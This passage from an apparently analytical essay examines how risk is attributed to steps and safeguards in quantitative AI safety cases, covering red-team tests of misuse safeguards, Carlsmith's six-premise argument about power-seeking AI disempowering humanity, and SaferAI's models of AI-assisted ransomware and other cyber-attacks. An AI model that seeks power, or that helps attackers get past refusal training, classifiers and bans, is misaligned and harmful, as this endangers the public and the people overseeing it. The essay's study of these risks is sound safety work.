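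Brown and Cox point out that attackers may also react to the defender's analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The attack ranked third then becomes the most likely, whichever attack that is. An attacker with little idea of what will work might instead choose the attack that the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed. If a defender publishes an attribution, attackers could respond to it in either way and make it misleading.

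Their example of plans A and B also shows how to choose a defence without knowing what the attacker will learn. The defender can protect heavily against B alone or partly against both. The example's figures imply the following expected deaths.

| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
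| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last row, the attacker chooses A when both plans would work.) Defending only against B is best if the attacker can't investigate, but much worse if they can investigate both plans. Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimisation*, which means choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. Here that is defending against both. This rule can be too cautious when the worst case is very unlikely, but it doesn't require the defender to guess a probability for what the attacker knows.

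### Attributions as a screening tool

A large risk model may have hundreds of steps, and estimating the effect of every possible safeguard on each would be impractical. The US nuclear industry has this problem because a reactor has thousands of components. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the US nuclear regulator that the best way to make decisions is to calculate how each option would change the risk of an accident. But it accepted importance measures where this calculation is hard, such as when sorting components into categories before deciding which need special treatment.

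The committee listed several limitations. Components that are unimportant individually may be important as a group. Gaps in the risk model, such as poor coverage of fires or human error, distort the scores. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. One scheme classifies a component as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.1, among other criteria. Every step in a single chain has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, so this scheme would classify them all as highly significant and screen out nothing. The committee wanted the experts who make the final decision to see results from alternative methods too.

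Attributions can also help decide what to study. Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with rough estimates, then looking for better data on the events with the highest Birnbaum importance. In the invented attack, an error of 0.05 in the assistance probability changes the risk by 0.015, while the same error in the attempt probability changes it by 0.010. Research money may still be better spent on the attempt probability if it is much more uncertain.

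A step's log gain shows the largest reduction a developer could achieve there by removing whatever the new model added. For attempts, this is 17%, from 0.6 to 0.5. This helps in checking proposals, because a safeguard expected to reduce attempts by more than 17% must do something other than undo the model's effect. An identity check does this by excluding people who would have attempted the attack anyway. The log gain is therefore not a limit on what other kinds of safeguard can do.

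A shortlist should therefore include the steps with large shares, any step that someone can cheaply make harder (even if its share is zero), and any common cause that could disable several safeguards.

### Choosing a portfolio

1. List specific measures with their prices, including measures that other organisations would have to carry out. "Reduce assistance" is not a measure, but a particular filter is.

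2. Estimate the effect of each combination on every factor. Two measures at the same step may catch the same people, and a measure at one step may change another.

3. Put the new factors into the risk model and recalculate the total risk for every combination that the budget allows. With ten measures there are at most 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

4. Repeat the calculation with different estimates of how well the measures work, and with attackers who switch to other tools or routes. Keep estimates that depend on the same assumption together.

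5. Compare the portfolios by remaining risk, and by expected damage if the severity of the attacks differs. If the best choice changes with an uncertain number, find out more about that number or choose a portfolio that does reasonably well across its range.

Suppose the developer can choose from four mitigations. An identity check costs $2 million, while a filter, a monitor that bans abusive accounts, and better defences at likely targets cost $1 million each. Alone, the check cuts attempts to 0.15, the filter cuts assistance to 0.3, and the defences cut success to 0.4. The monitor alone cuts assistance to 0.32 and attempts to 0.54. The filter and the monitor overlap, so together they cut assistance only to 0.28. The check and the monitor reinforce each other, because a banned person can't easily open a new account, and together they cut attempts to 0.105. The developer can spend the full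 $3 million in four ways.

| Portfolio | Attempt | Assistance | Success | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, monitor and defences | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.0605 |
| Check and defences | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0240 |
| Check and filter | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.0225 |
| Check and monitor | 0.105 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.0168 |

A developer guided by the log gains would probably choose the first portfolio, which directs two thirds of the money mainly at assistance and the rest at success. It leaves 3.6 times as much risk as funding the check and the monitor would.

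The best choice changes if people denied access try other tools. Suppose again that people the model refuses give up, and that the defences work equally well against attackers who use other tools. If more than about 5% of the people denied access would otherwise succeed with another tool, the best choice becomes the check and the defences. Above about 12%, it becomes the filter, the monitor and the defences, without the check. The developer would learn more from investigating how well those other tools work than from refining the attribution.

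## Crediting claims and safeguards in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the practice to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted it after the Windscale fire of 1957. A safety case divides a top-level claim, such as "this AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyber-attack", into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is lacking, even in older industries.

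Once someone attaches probabilities to the claims in a safety case, readers will want to know which claim accounts for most of the doubt, or which safeguard for most of the protection. Before they divide up the doubt or protection, they need to know what kind of probabilities they have.

### Confidence and event probability

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecast to explain the difference between event probability and confidence. A forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and such predictions have been right 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are, and it would still apply if the forecast itself were a probability. Likewise, the claim "the risk of a major attack this year is below 1%" contains an *event probability*, and a reviewer's *confidence* is the probability that this claim is true.

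The two can be combined. Let c be the confidence in a claim, r the highest risk the claim allows, and r′ the highest risk if the claim is false. The overall probability of harm is then at most

$$c\,r+(1-c)\,r'.$$

Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can make a strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more. Suppose the risk would be 0.1 if the claim were false. A claim that the risk is below 0.001, held with 80% confidence, bounds the overall risk at 0.021. A claim that it is below 0.01, held with 99% confidence, bounds it at 0.011, so the weaker claim gives more assurance here.

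A claim's share of the doubt is different from its share of the risk, because the claim a reviewer doubts most may concern a failure that would do little damage.

### How doubts add up

A top-level claim usually needs several smaller claims to be true together. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of five claims, and the claims are independent, confidence in all five is 0.95⁵, or 0.77. If nobody knows how the claims are related, confidence in all five is still at least 0.75. The probability that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the separate doubts, so

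$$P(\text{all true})\ \ge\ 1-\sum_i(1-c_i)=1-5\times0.05=0.75.$$

The sum counts a case twice if two claims are false in it, so the bound is exact only when no two claims can be false together. If all five claims are false in the same cases, confidence that all five are true is 0.95.

Barrett and colleagues take this *sum of doubts* and the simple product from Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed for building and checking safety cases. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) confirm that the bound from the sum of doubts needs no assumption about dependence, though Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that both calculations assume independence.

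Barrett and colleagues work through the claim that a developer would detect a new type of cyber-attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. They split it into three smaller claims, which allow one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut down the system. Four side conditions, such as no time being lost between these stages, bring the number of elements to seven. With illustrative confidences of 0.6 to 0.9 in the elements, the product is 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, which is more than 1, so the lower bound on overall confidence is zero. Reaching 95% confidence overall would require about 99.3% in each element, and the example is only a fragment of a full safety case.

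These results understate confidence in the seven-day claim itself. If detection took two days and revision took three, the claim about detection would be false, but the developer would still meet the deadline. Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because adding even a slightly doubtful claim lowers the total.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. They now choose a formula according to how the smaller claims support the larger one. When two claims separately support the same conclusion, the formula multiplies the doubts. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, if the two fail independently. Safeguards often don't fail independently, and evidence may not either. For three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8,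 their formulas give results from 0.55 to 0.997. They conclude that the seven-day example is indeed a chain, because each claim is conditional on the success of the previous stage.

Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and one had a positive view. They conclude that such numbers are most useful for comparing versions of an argument.

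### A safety case that estimates risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes the event probability in its argument. A hypothetical developer has to show that an AI assistant won't raise the expected harm from misuse above a threshold. The developer is concerned about novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

The developer pays a *red team* to try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how long this takes. When a tester would have been banned in this main test, the developer adds time to their record instead, because constant bans would interrupt the search for weaknesses. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

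An *uplift model* then converts time into risk by combining a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work with the amount of work novices are willing to do. Safeguards increase the time needed for the same chance of success, so more people give up. The final figure is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk if the developer had never released it.

Under this method, the delays from each safeguard add up, but the reductions in risk do not. Suppose every novice gives up after 30 days of trying to evade safeguards, and that bans and classifiers that block harmful requests each add 20 days of delay. Either safeguard alone would stop nobody, but together they would stop everyone. The Shapley value gives each half the credit, yet a developer who dropped the bans would lose all of the protection, not half.

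The estimate also depends on claims that aren't given probabilities, such as the claims that the red team is more competent than the average novice and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The outline of the safety case contains eleven claims that it doesn't break down further. A reviewer who was 95% confident in each claim would be 57% confident that all eleven were true if they were independent, and at least 45% confident even if they weren't. Clymer and colleagues try to allow for such doubts by making their estimates conservative, which is sensible, but the reviewer still has to judge how much doubt the margin covers.

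### Grouping the steps differently

Nothing forces an author to divide an argument into a particular number of claims, and the division can change the attribution. In the invented attack, the attempt step has 8.6% of the raw-scale Shapley value. Suppose we merge assistance and success into one step, "the attacker gets help and succeeds", whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.20. The attempt step's value becomes

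$$0.1\times\frac{0.02+0.20}{2}=0.011,$$

which is 10% of the rise of 0.11. No probability has changed. But assistance and success now always switch together, so the average no longer includes orders in which the attempt step switches between them. On the log scale, the attempt step has 7.3% either way.

The effect is much larger when the factors change a lot. If two factors each rise a thousandfold, each gets half the credit on the raw scale. If the analyst splits the second factor into two that each rise about 32-fold, the first factor's share drops to 34% on the raw scale but stays at 50% on the log scale.

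With an all-zero baseline, splitting a claim in two raises its combined share of the credit, as it did for the assistance step. A team could therefore get more credit for its safeguard by presenting it as two claims instead of one.

Surprisal shares avoid this problem if the probabilities of the new steps multiply to the probability of the old step. The product may differ when people estimate the new steps from scratch.

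### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines such a catastrophe roughly as an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. The argument has six premises, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier ones are true. For each premise, the last column shows how many of 1,000 imagined futures avoid the catastrophe because that premise is the first to fail.

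| Premise | Probability | Surprisal share | Futures that stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power, at a feasible cost | 0.65 | 14.5% | 350 |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 0.80 | 7.5% | 130 |
| 3. Making such systems safe from unintended power-seeking is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive | 0.40 | 30.9% | 312 |
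| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 14.5% | 73 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.40 | 30.9% | 81 |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 1.7% | 3 |

The product is 0.051, so about 51 of the 1,000 futures end in catastrophe. Premises 3 and 5 have equal surprisal shares because they have equal probabilities, but almost four times as many futures stop at premise 3 because more reach it. Either column could support a statement about "where our safety comes from".

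In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, which isn't enough to attribute the rise to particular premises. Doubling the probability of premise 5 to 0.8 would bring the total to 10.3%, and premise 5 would get all the credit. Multiplying the probability of each of the first five premises by 1.15 would have the same effect, but each would get a fifth of the log gain.

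Carlsmith also restates the original argument in three premises, with probabilities of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20. The product is again about 5%, but the surprisal shares are now 14%, 34% and 52%. The third premise, that misaligned systems will disempower humans on a catastrophic scale, covers what premises 4 to 6 covered in the original, where their shares totaled 47%. It now has the largest share, whereas premises 3 and 5 tied for the largest before. Carlsmith dropped the premise about incentives and re-estimated the others without it, so the new shares aren't simply sums of the old ones.

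*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently again. It maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own list, in which misalignment and power-seeking are separate claims. The list also has a claim about AI systems' awareness of their situation, while Carlsmith includes a related kind of awareness in premise 1.

### Do long chains understate risk?

Some readers thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was too low because of how he had built the argument. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* says the decomposition may bias people towards low estimates because it treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs explaining, when one could instead ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. The review compares this with AI researcher Nate Soares's objection that the risk may be more naturally disjunctive, with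 many ways for things to go wrong.

The more general charge is the "multiple-stage fallacy", which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named. The fallacy is to list many stages on the way to an outcome, give each a moderate probability, and multiply them into a small number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination in 2016. Silver's figures implied that even after passing the first four stages, Trump would have at most a 25% chance of passing the last two. In late March, prediction markets gave him about 75%.

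Yudkowsky's first explanation, quoted by jefftk (2016) in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that people fail to use conditional probabilities. They don't really imagine that the earlier stages have happened, or ask what that would teach them about the later ones. Another explanation is that people avoid high probabilities for fear of overconfidence. *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

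Reluctance to give high probabilities distorts attributions as well as totals. In a chain with one uncertain step at 0.5 and nine near-certain steps at 0.99, the product is 0.46 and the uncertain step accounts for 88% of the surprisal. If an expert won't go above 0.9 for any step, the product falls to 0.19 and the uncertain step's share to 42%, so more than half of the surprisal is attributed to steps that hardly ever fail.

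Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible. He also agrees that his six premises give only a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all of them being true, and would add a percentage point or two for this. But in the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he argues that a short argument has its own bias, because leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to go wrong for it to be true. The three-premise version was partly a test for bias, and it gave nearly the same total as the six-premise version. He admits the test was weak because he was already used to thinking in six premises.

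*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests that listing alternatives can produce the opposite error. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a probability of 1%, the total is about 10%. Someone who is reluctant to give any route less than 5% will get 40%.

The chain rule is exact, so the dispute is about how well people estimate the factors, and declaring one form of argument correct can't settle it. An author can at least estimate the total directly, through a short chain and through a long one, and explain any large gap between the estimates.

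Part of the disagreement over Carlsmith's figure also concerns the two kinds of probability. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected that 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, which the commenter found far too confident. The arithmetic is right, but Carlsmith had little confidence in the figure itself. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%.

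### Where evidence and work are most valuable

Premises 3 and 5 have the same surprisal share, but premise 3 is easier to study. Researchers can test today's AI systems for unintended power-seeking, but they cannot observe how the world would respond after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage.

A premise's share can also fall when the total risk rises. If premise 1 came true, its probability would rise to 1 and its surprisal share would fall to zero, while the total risk would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. Anyone who used the shares to decide what to monitor would stop monitoring premise 1 just after it had raised the risk.

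As in the invented attack, the share matters even less for work that reduces the risk, and some projects would affect several premises. A reliable way to detect hidden power-seeking before deployment would probably lower the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5.

Barrett and colleagues try to solve the related problem of which doubt about a safety case to investigate first. Their score adds the probability that a doubt is justified to the gain in overall confidence from refuting it, then divides the sum by the effort needed to investigate. All three inputs are on a scale from 0 to 1. In the seven-day example, one doubt is that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks. Refuting it would raise overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, and its score is (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6, or 1.38. The other doubt is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. Refuting it would raise confidence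 only to 0.20, and its score is (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8, or 0.85.

Including effort improves on ranking by share, but adding the probability and effort to the gain in confidence is a mistake, because the gains are so small that they barely affect the total. A doubt with a 0.9 probability of being justified and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.5 and rank first even if resolving it made no difference to overall confidence. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing different weights, which would help somewhat.

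A better question would be what the developer would do differently after each possible answer. Refuting either doubt would leave confidence at 25% or less, so neither result would justify deployment. Confirming the second doubt could lead the developer to give an independent body authority over shutdowns, which might be worthwhile in itself.

### Reviewing credit for safeguards

Suppose a safety case reports that refusal training provides 27% of the risk reduction, classifiers 64% and account bans 9%. These figures are based on a yearly risk of 0.1 without safeguards and 0.004 with them. The safeguards work independently. Refusal training lets through 50% of harmful attempts, classifiers 10% and account bans 80%.

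| Safeguard | Shapley share of the reduction | Share if added first | Share if added last | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 27% | 52% | 4% | 0.008 |
| Classifiers | 64% | 94% | 38% | 0.040 |
| Account bans | 9% | 21% | 1% | 0.005 |

A reviewer should insist on seeing the last column. Removing refusal training would undo only 4% of the reduction, far less than its 27% Shapley share suggests, because the other safeguards would stop most of what it now stops. In the earlier example with the 30-day limit, the Shapley share understated the effect of removal. A reader can't tell from the shares alone whether they overstate or understate that effect. Even the 4% may sound too reassuring, since removing refusal training would double the remaining risk.

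The reviewer should also ask where the reduction starts and ends. Clymer and colleagues compare the final risk with the risk if the assistant didn't exist. If the risk without the assistant were 0.002 in this example, the assistant would now add 0.002, and without refusal training it would add 0.006, three times as much. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment and neglecting earlier decisions, such as changing a model's initial training to limit dangerous capabilities. If the developer made such a change before measuring the risk "without safeguards", the starting point already includes its effect, so the change gets no credit, however much it reduced the risk.

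The reviewer should also check whether anyone tested the safeguards together. A ban rate measured among all suspicious users may not apply to the few who can fool the classifiers. If the developer evaluated some safeguards separately, the reviewer should ask for a test of the full system, or at least for the total risk under a pessimistic assumption about overlap. The safety case should also identify any claim on which every safeguard's credit depends. For example, if the red team's requests don't represent what attackers ask for, all three shares are wrong.

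A reviewer who has the underlying probabilities can check in minutes whether merging two safeguards or splitting one would change the ranking. This check is impossible if the safety case publishes only attribution percentages.

Finally, the reviewer should ask what happens when the safeguards stop working. Clymer and colleagues assume, as a placeholder, that the developer can correct a growing risk within a month. Using the figures above, and assuming the risk is spread evenly over the year, one month without any working safeguards would raise the year's risk from 0.004 to about 0.012. The developer should say how likely such a month is and whether the risk threshold allows for one.

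## A published case: attribution in nine AI cyber-attack models

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, applied log gains to AI-assisted cyber-attacks in its December 2025 study of nine attack models, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al.). It applied surprisal shares to such attacks in a later post on the forum LessWrong. For one of the nine models, the paper gives enough inputs for an outsider to redo part of the attribution.

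### How SaferAI built the models

Each model combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. SaferAI grades attackers by "operational capacity" (OC). OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, OC2 is one to three people with about $10,000, and OC3 is a team of about ten professionals with up to $1 million. OC4 is a leading state hacking institution, and OC5 is the top-priority cyber unit of a leading state.

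| Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small firms and regional banks | Phishing, then altering invoices |
| OC2 | Data-rich organisations such as law firms | Buying passwords, stealing data, extortion |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing for login details to sell |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers and telecoms companies | Flooding a service with traffic |
| OC3 | Small enterprises | Ransomware |
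| OC3 | Large enterprises | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| OC4 | Multi-state electricity company | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage with self-rewriting malware |

Each model multiplies four main factors: the number of attackers, yearly attempts per attacker, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and damage per success. For ransomware against small enterprises without AI, the most likely values are 10 groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a success probability of 0.064 and damage of about $0.8 million per success. Multiplying these gives $102 million a year.

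The success probability depends on a chain of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The five that matter most below are *initial access* (getting into the network), *execution* (running malicious code there), *privilege escalation* (gaining an administrator's powers), *lateral movement* (spreading to other machines) and *impact* (encrypting the victim's files).

SaferAI estimated every factor at three levels of AI capability: a baseline with no useful AI, the best AI of late 2025, and a hypothetical AI that solves the hardest tasks in two hacking benchmarks. The procedure follows the companion methods paper by Murray and colleagues. For the small-enterprise ransomware model, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave 50 best guesses with ranges, discussed them with the others in an online workshop, then gave a final set. This cost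 about $10,000 and took eight weeks, so for the other eight models SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts.

### The formula and the reasons for it

The study attributes the change in the logarithm of the risk. If z is the set of factors that have switched to their values with AI, and zᶜ the set that have not, the value of z is

$$f(z)=\log\Bigl(\prod_{j\in z}U(j)\prod_{k\in z^c}B(k)\Bigr),$$

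where U(j) is the mean of factor j with AI and B(k) is the mean of factor k at baseline. Each factor's Shapley value φ is then its log gain. (The paper describes its sum over orders loosely, and a literal reading would make every value too small by the same proportion, which doesn't affect the shares.) To compare models, SaferAI divides by the sum of the absolute values:

$$\phi'(x_i)=\frac{\phi(x_i)}{\sum_j|\phi(x_j)|}\times100.$$

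SaferAI gives three reasons for using logarithms. They suit a model made of multiplied factors, they make the calculation easy, and they avoid splitting credit among factors in a way that gives necessary ones too little.

Logarithms solve only part of the problem. The point about splitting credit holds, because regrouping the other factors can't change a log gain, but a necessary step that AI has left unchanged still gets no credit.

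### What the attributions show

None of the four main factors stands out across the nine models. A factor that accounts for much of the change in one model may be negligible or negative in another. Attempts per attacker is never the largest factor. The five attack steps defined above have more influence than the other steps, but there is no consistent pattern. Initial access is a leading factor in many models and negative in some others.

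With late-2025 AI, expected losses increase most, proportionally, for phishing by amateurs, and fall for large-enterprise ransomware and espionage. In the espionage model all four factors fall, so all four shares are negative.

For small-enterprise ransomware, the paper lists each step's most likely value at baseline and the simulated experts' most likely values with AI. The shares below are log gains calculated from those values.

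| Step | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Benchmarks solved | Share, late 2025 | Share, benchmarks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 20% | 33% |
| Execution | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 41% | 25% |
| Privilege escalation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 17% | 22% |
| Lateral movement | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 16% | 12% |
| Impact | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6% | 7% |

SaferAI's charts use means rather than most likely values, so their shares will differ. Even so, the table shows that small changes in the probabilities can change the ranking. Together, the five late-2025 gains multiply the success probability by only 1.63. The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by up to 6% on average, and a 6% error in one probability changes its log gain by about 0.06, while the entire log gain for lateral movement is 0.077.

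In the table, lateral movement's share also falls from 16% to 12% even though its log gain rises, because the other steps gain more. Anyone comparing shares across capability levels could take the drop to mean that better AI helps less with lateral movement.

### Bottlenecks and uplift

The LessWrong post focuses on small-enterprise ransomware and uses the human experts' estimates. It measures uplift by log gain and bottlenecks by surprisal share. With late-2025 AI, privilege escalation accounts for most of the rise in success probability, and lateral movement accounts for little. Privilege escalation was the larger bottleneck of the two at baseline, but lateral movement is larger with AI.

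These results fit together because a step's log gain is exactly the surprisal that AI has removed from it. If b is the baseline probability and u the probability with AI,

$$-\ln u=-\ln b-\ln\frac{u}{b}.$$

The example below uses baseline means of 0.62 and 0.64, which are roughly what SaferAI's published ranges imply. The values with AI are invented.

| | Privilege escalation | Lateral movement |
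|---|---|---|
| Probability at baseline | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Probability with AI | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Surprisal at baseline | 0.478 | 0.446 |
| Log gain | 0.255 | 0.031 |
| Surprisal with AI | 0.223 | 0.416 |

Privilege escalation starts out slightly harder than lateral movement. AI cuts the surprisal of privilege escalation by more than half but barely reduces that of lateral movement, so lateral movement becomes the harder step.

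The baseline ranking is very close, and it depends on whether the analyst uses the most likely values or the means. SaferAI's most likely values are 0.70 for privilege escalation and 0.65 for lateral movement, which would already make lateral movement the greater bottleneck. But the range for privilege escalation runs from 0.25 to 0.90, and its long lower tail pulls the mean below that of lateral movement. The reversal that the post reports therefore depends partly on the width of this baseline range, which SaferAI set itself and made wide because it lacked good statistics.

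The log gain shows a defender which old assumptions are out of date. In this example, undoing AI's effect on privilege escalation would cut successful attacks by about 23%, compared with 3% for lateral movement, so a company might reasonably review its administrator accounts. Surprisal shows which existing defences prevent the most attacks from succeeding. If lateral movement became certain to succeed, successful attacks would rise by 52%, compared with 25% for privilege escalation, so the company might also take care not to weaken the barriers between its machines.

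Choosing a new safeguard requires information that the shares don't contain. SaferAI's notes on the ransomware model list multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, as a defence at both steps. They cite a survey in which 34% of medium-sized companies used it, against 87% of large ones. If it lowered the probability of privilege escalation from 0.80 to 0.60 and of lateral movement from 0.66 to 0.50, successful attacks would fall by 43%, yet nothing in either set of shares would have led a defender to it. The post reasonably says that defenders may invest in the bottlenecks or in the more vulnerable stages, depending on their situation, but this means the same chart can be used to justify opposite decisions.

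### Two steps, two benchmarks

The contrast between the two steps may also come partly from how SaferAI represented late-2025 AI. The experts estimated each step's probability for an imagined AI that could solve every task in a benchmark up to a given difficulty. The benchmark for privilege escalation was BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The benchmark for lateral movement was Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. SaferAI notes that neither benchmark fits lateral movement well.

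To save time, SaferAI asked the human experts about only five tasks from each benchmark. It judged that late-2025 AI could solve roughly the first 20 of Cybench's 42 tasks. The five tasks included the 11th and the 24th but none in between, so SaferAI rounded down to the 11th, which the fastest human team had solved in 11 minutes. The experts' estimate for lateral movement therefore applies to an AI much weaker than the best available.

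On BountyBench, the best agent had found five flaws, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. SaferAI then used the experts' answers for a task it describes as ranked 13th. But the paper's table of selected tasks ranks that task 16th, and the 13th is a different flaw in the same program. If the table is right, the rule should have led to the next task down in the table, ranked 3rd.

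So the estimate for lateral movement is based on an AI that is too weak, and the estimate for privilege escalation may be based on one that is too strong. Both errors would push the attribution toward the result SaferAI reports. The experts' estimates also rose faster with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench, which would add to the effect. SaferAI could check this by recomputing the shares with lateral movement set to the 24th Cybench task and privilege escalation set to the 3rd BountyBench task. If privilege escalation still has the largest share by a wide margin, the finding is sound.

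### Dividing by absolute values

Suppose two attack steps have log gains of 0.7 and −0.5, and damage has a log gain of 0.1. The gains add up to 0.3, so the risk rises by 35%. Dividing each gain by 0.3 would give shares of 233%, −167% and 33%, which are hard to interpret, and the shares would be undefined if the gains added up to zero. SaferAI's method instead divides by 1.3, the sum of the gains' absolute values, which gives 54%, −38% and 8%. These shares look more sensible, but they add up to 23%, not 100%.

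This normalisation brings back the dependence on grouping that logarithms had removed. If we merge the two attack steps into a single success factor, its log gain is 0.2, while damage's is still 0.1. The success factor's share is then 67%, and damage's share rises from 8% to 33% although no estimate has changed. The study groups the factors this way. One chart shows the four main factors and another breaks the success probability into steps, some of them negative, so a reader can't combine the two charts by multiplying their percentages.

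The percentages also omit the size of the effect. Log gains of 0.07, −0.05 and 0.01 would also produce 54%, −38% and 8%, though the risk would rise by only 3%. SaferAI reports the change in total risk in a separate chart, which helps, but publishing the ratios themselves would be simpler. In this example they are 2.01, 0.61 and 1.11, which readers can multiply to get about 1.35.

### Negative shares that AI may not have caused

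SaferAI traces many of the negative shares to two causes. The simulated experts sometimes wrote that AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which can lower a factor's mean even when its most likely value rises.

For quantities such as the number of attackers, the study uses a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. Suppose the baseline has a minimum of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If a simulated expert's estimate with AI raises the most likely value to 12 but has a range of 5 to 25, the mean falls to 13 and the log gain is −0.59. The attribution then shows a large decrease in the number of attackers, even though the expert raised the most likely number.

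The baseline comes from published data with expert review, while the AI values were elicited from simulated experts. One remedy would be to have the same simulated experts estimate the baseline too, and compute the log gains from their two sets of answers. Any habit of giving narrow ranges would then affect both sets.

The simulated experts' estimates for quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts', which could also distort the comparison between the main factors. Suppose human experts thought that AI would triple the number of attackers and raise the success probability by half. The number of attackers would get 73% of the credit and the success probability 27%. If the simulated experts' estimate of the number of attackers were 70% lower, it would be 0.9 times the baseline instead of three times, and the shares would be −21% and 79%. Eight of the nine models rely on simulated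 experts, so this casts doubt on the finding that attempts per attacker is never the largest factor.

Human experts also make mistakes. One of the nine gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. If the other eight had left that factor at its baseline value, this one answer would have produced a log gain of −0.077, as large as the simulated experts' gain for lateral movement but with the opposite sign.

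### Does the attribution explain the expected risk?

SaferAI's simulation draws all the factors from one randomly chosen expert at a time, so the average over many draws is a proper expected risk. The attribution instead uses each factor's mean over all the experts, so its log gains add up to the logarithm of the product of those means. That product is too low when experts who give high estimates for one factor also give high estimates for the others. Scaling the shares to 100% hides this error.

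The gap is probably largest for the human experts, who disagreed more than the simulated experts, especially about quantities. The mean risk in the human experts' results lies above the middle half of the simulated values, so a minority of very high draws accounts for much of that mean. Anyone with the full models could measure the gap by multiplying the four ratios of means and comparing the product with the reported rise in expected risk. Averaging complete raw-scale attributions, one per expert, would eliminate the gap.

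Multiplying most likely values is even less reliable than multiplying means. For late-2025 AI, multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values for every step gives a success probability of 11%, but the most common success probability in the simulation is 1.6%, and 90% of the values lie between 0.4% and 15%. SaferAI warns that combining most likely values like this is statistically unsound.

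### Steps that nobody re-estimated

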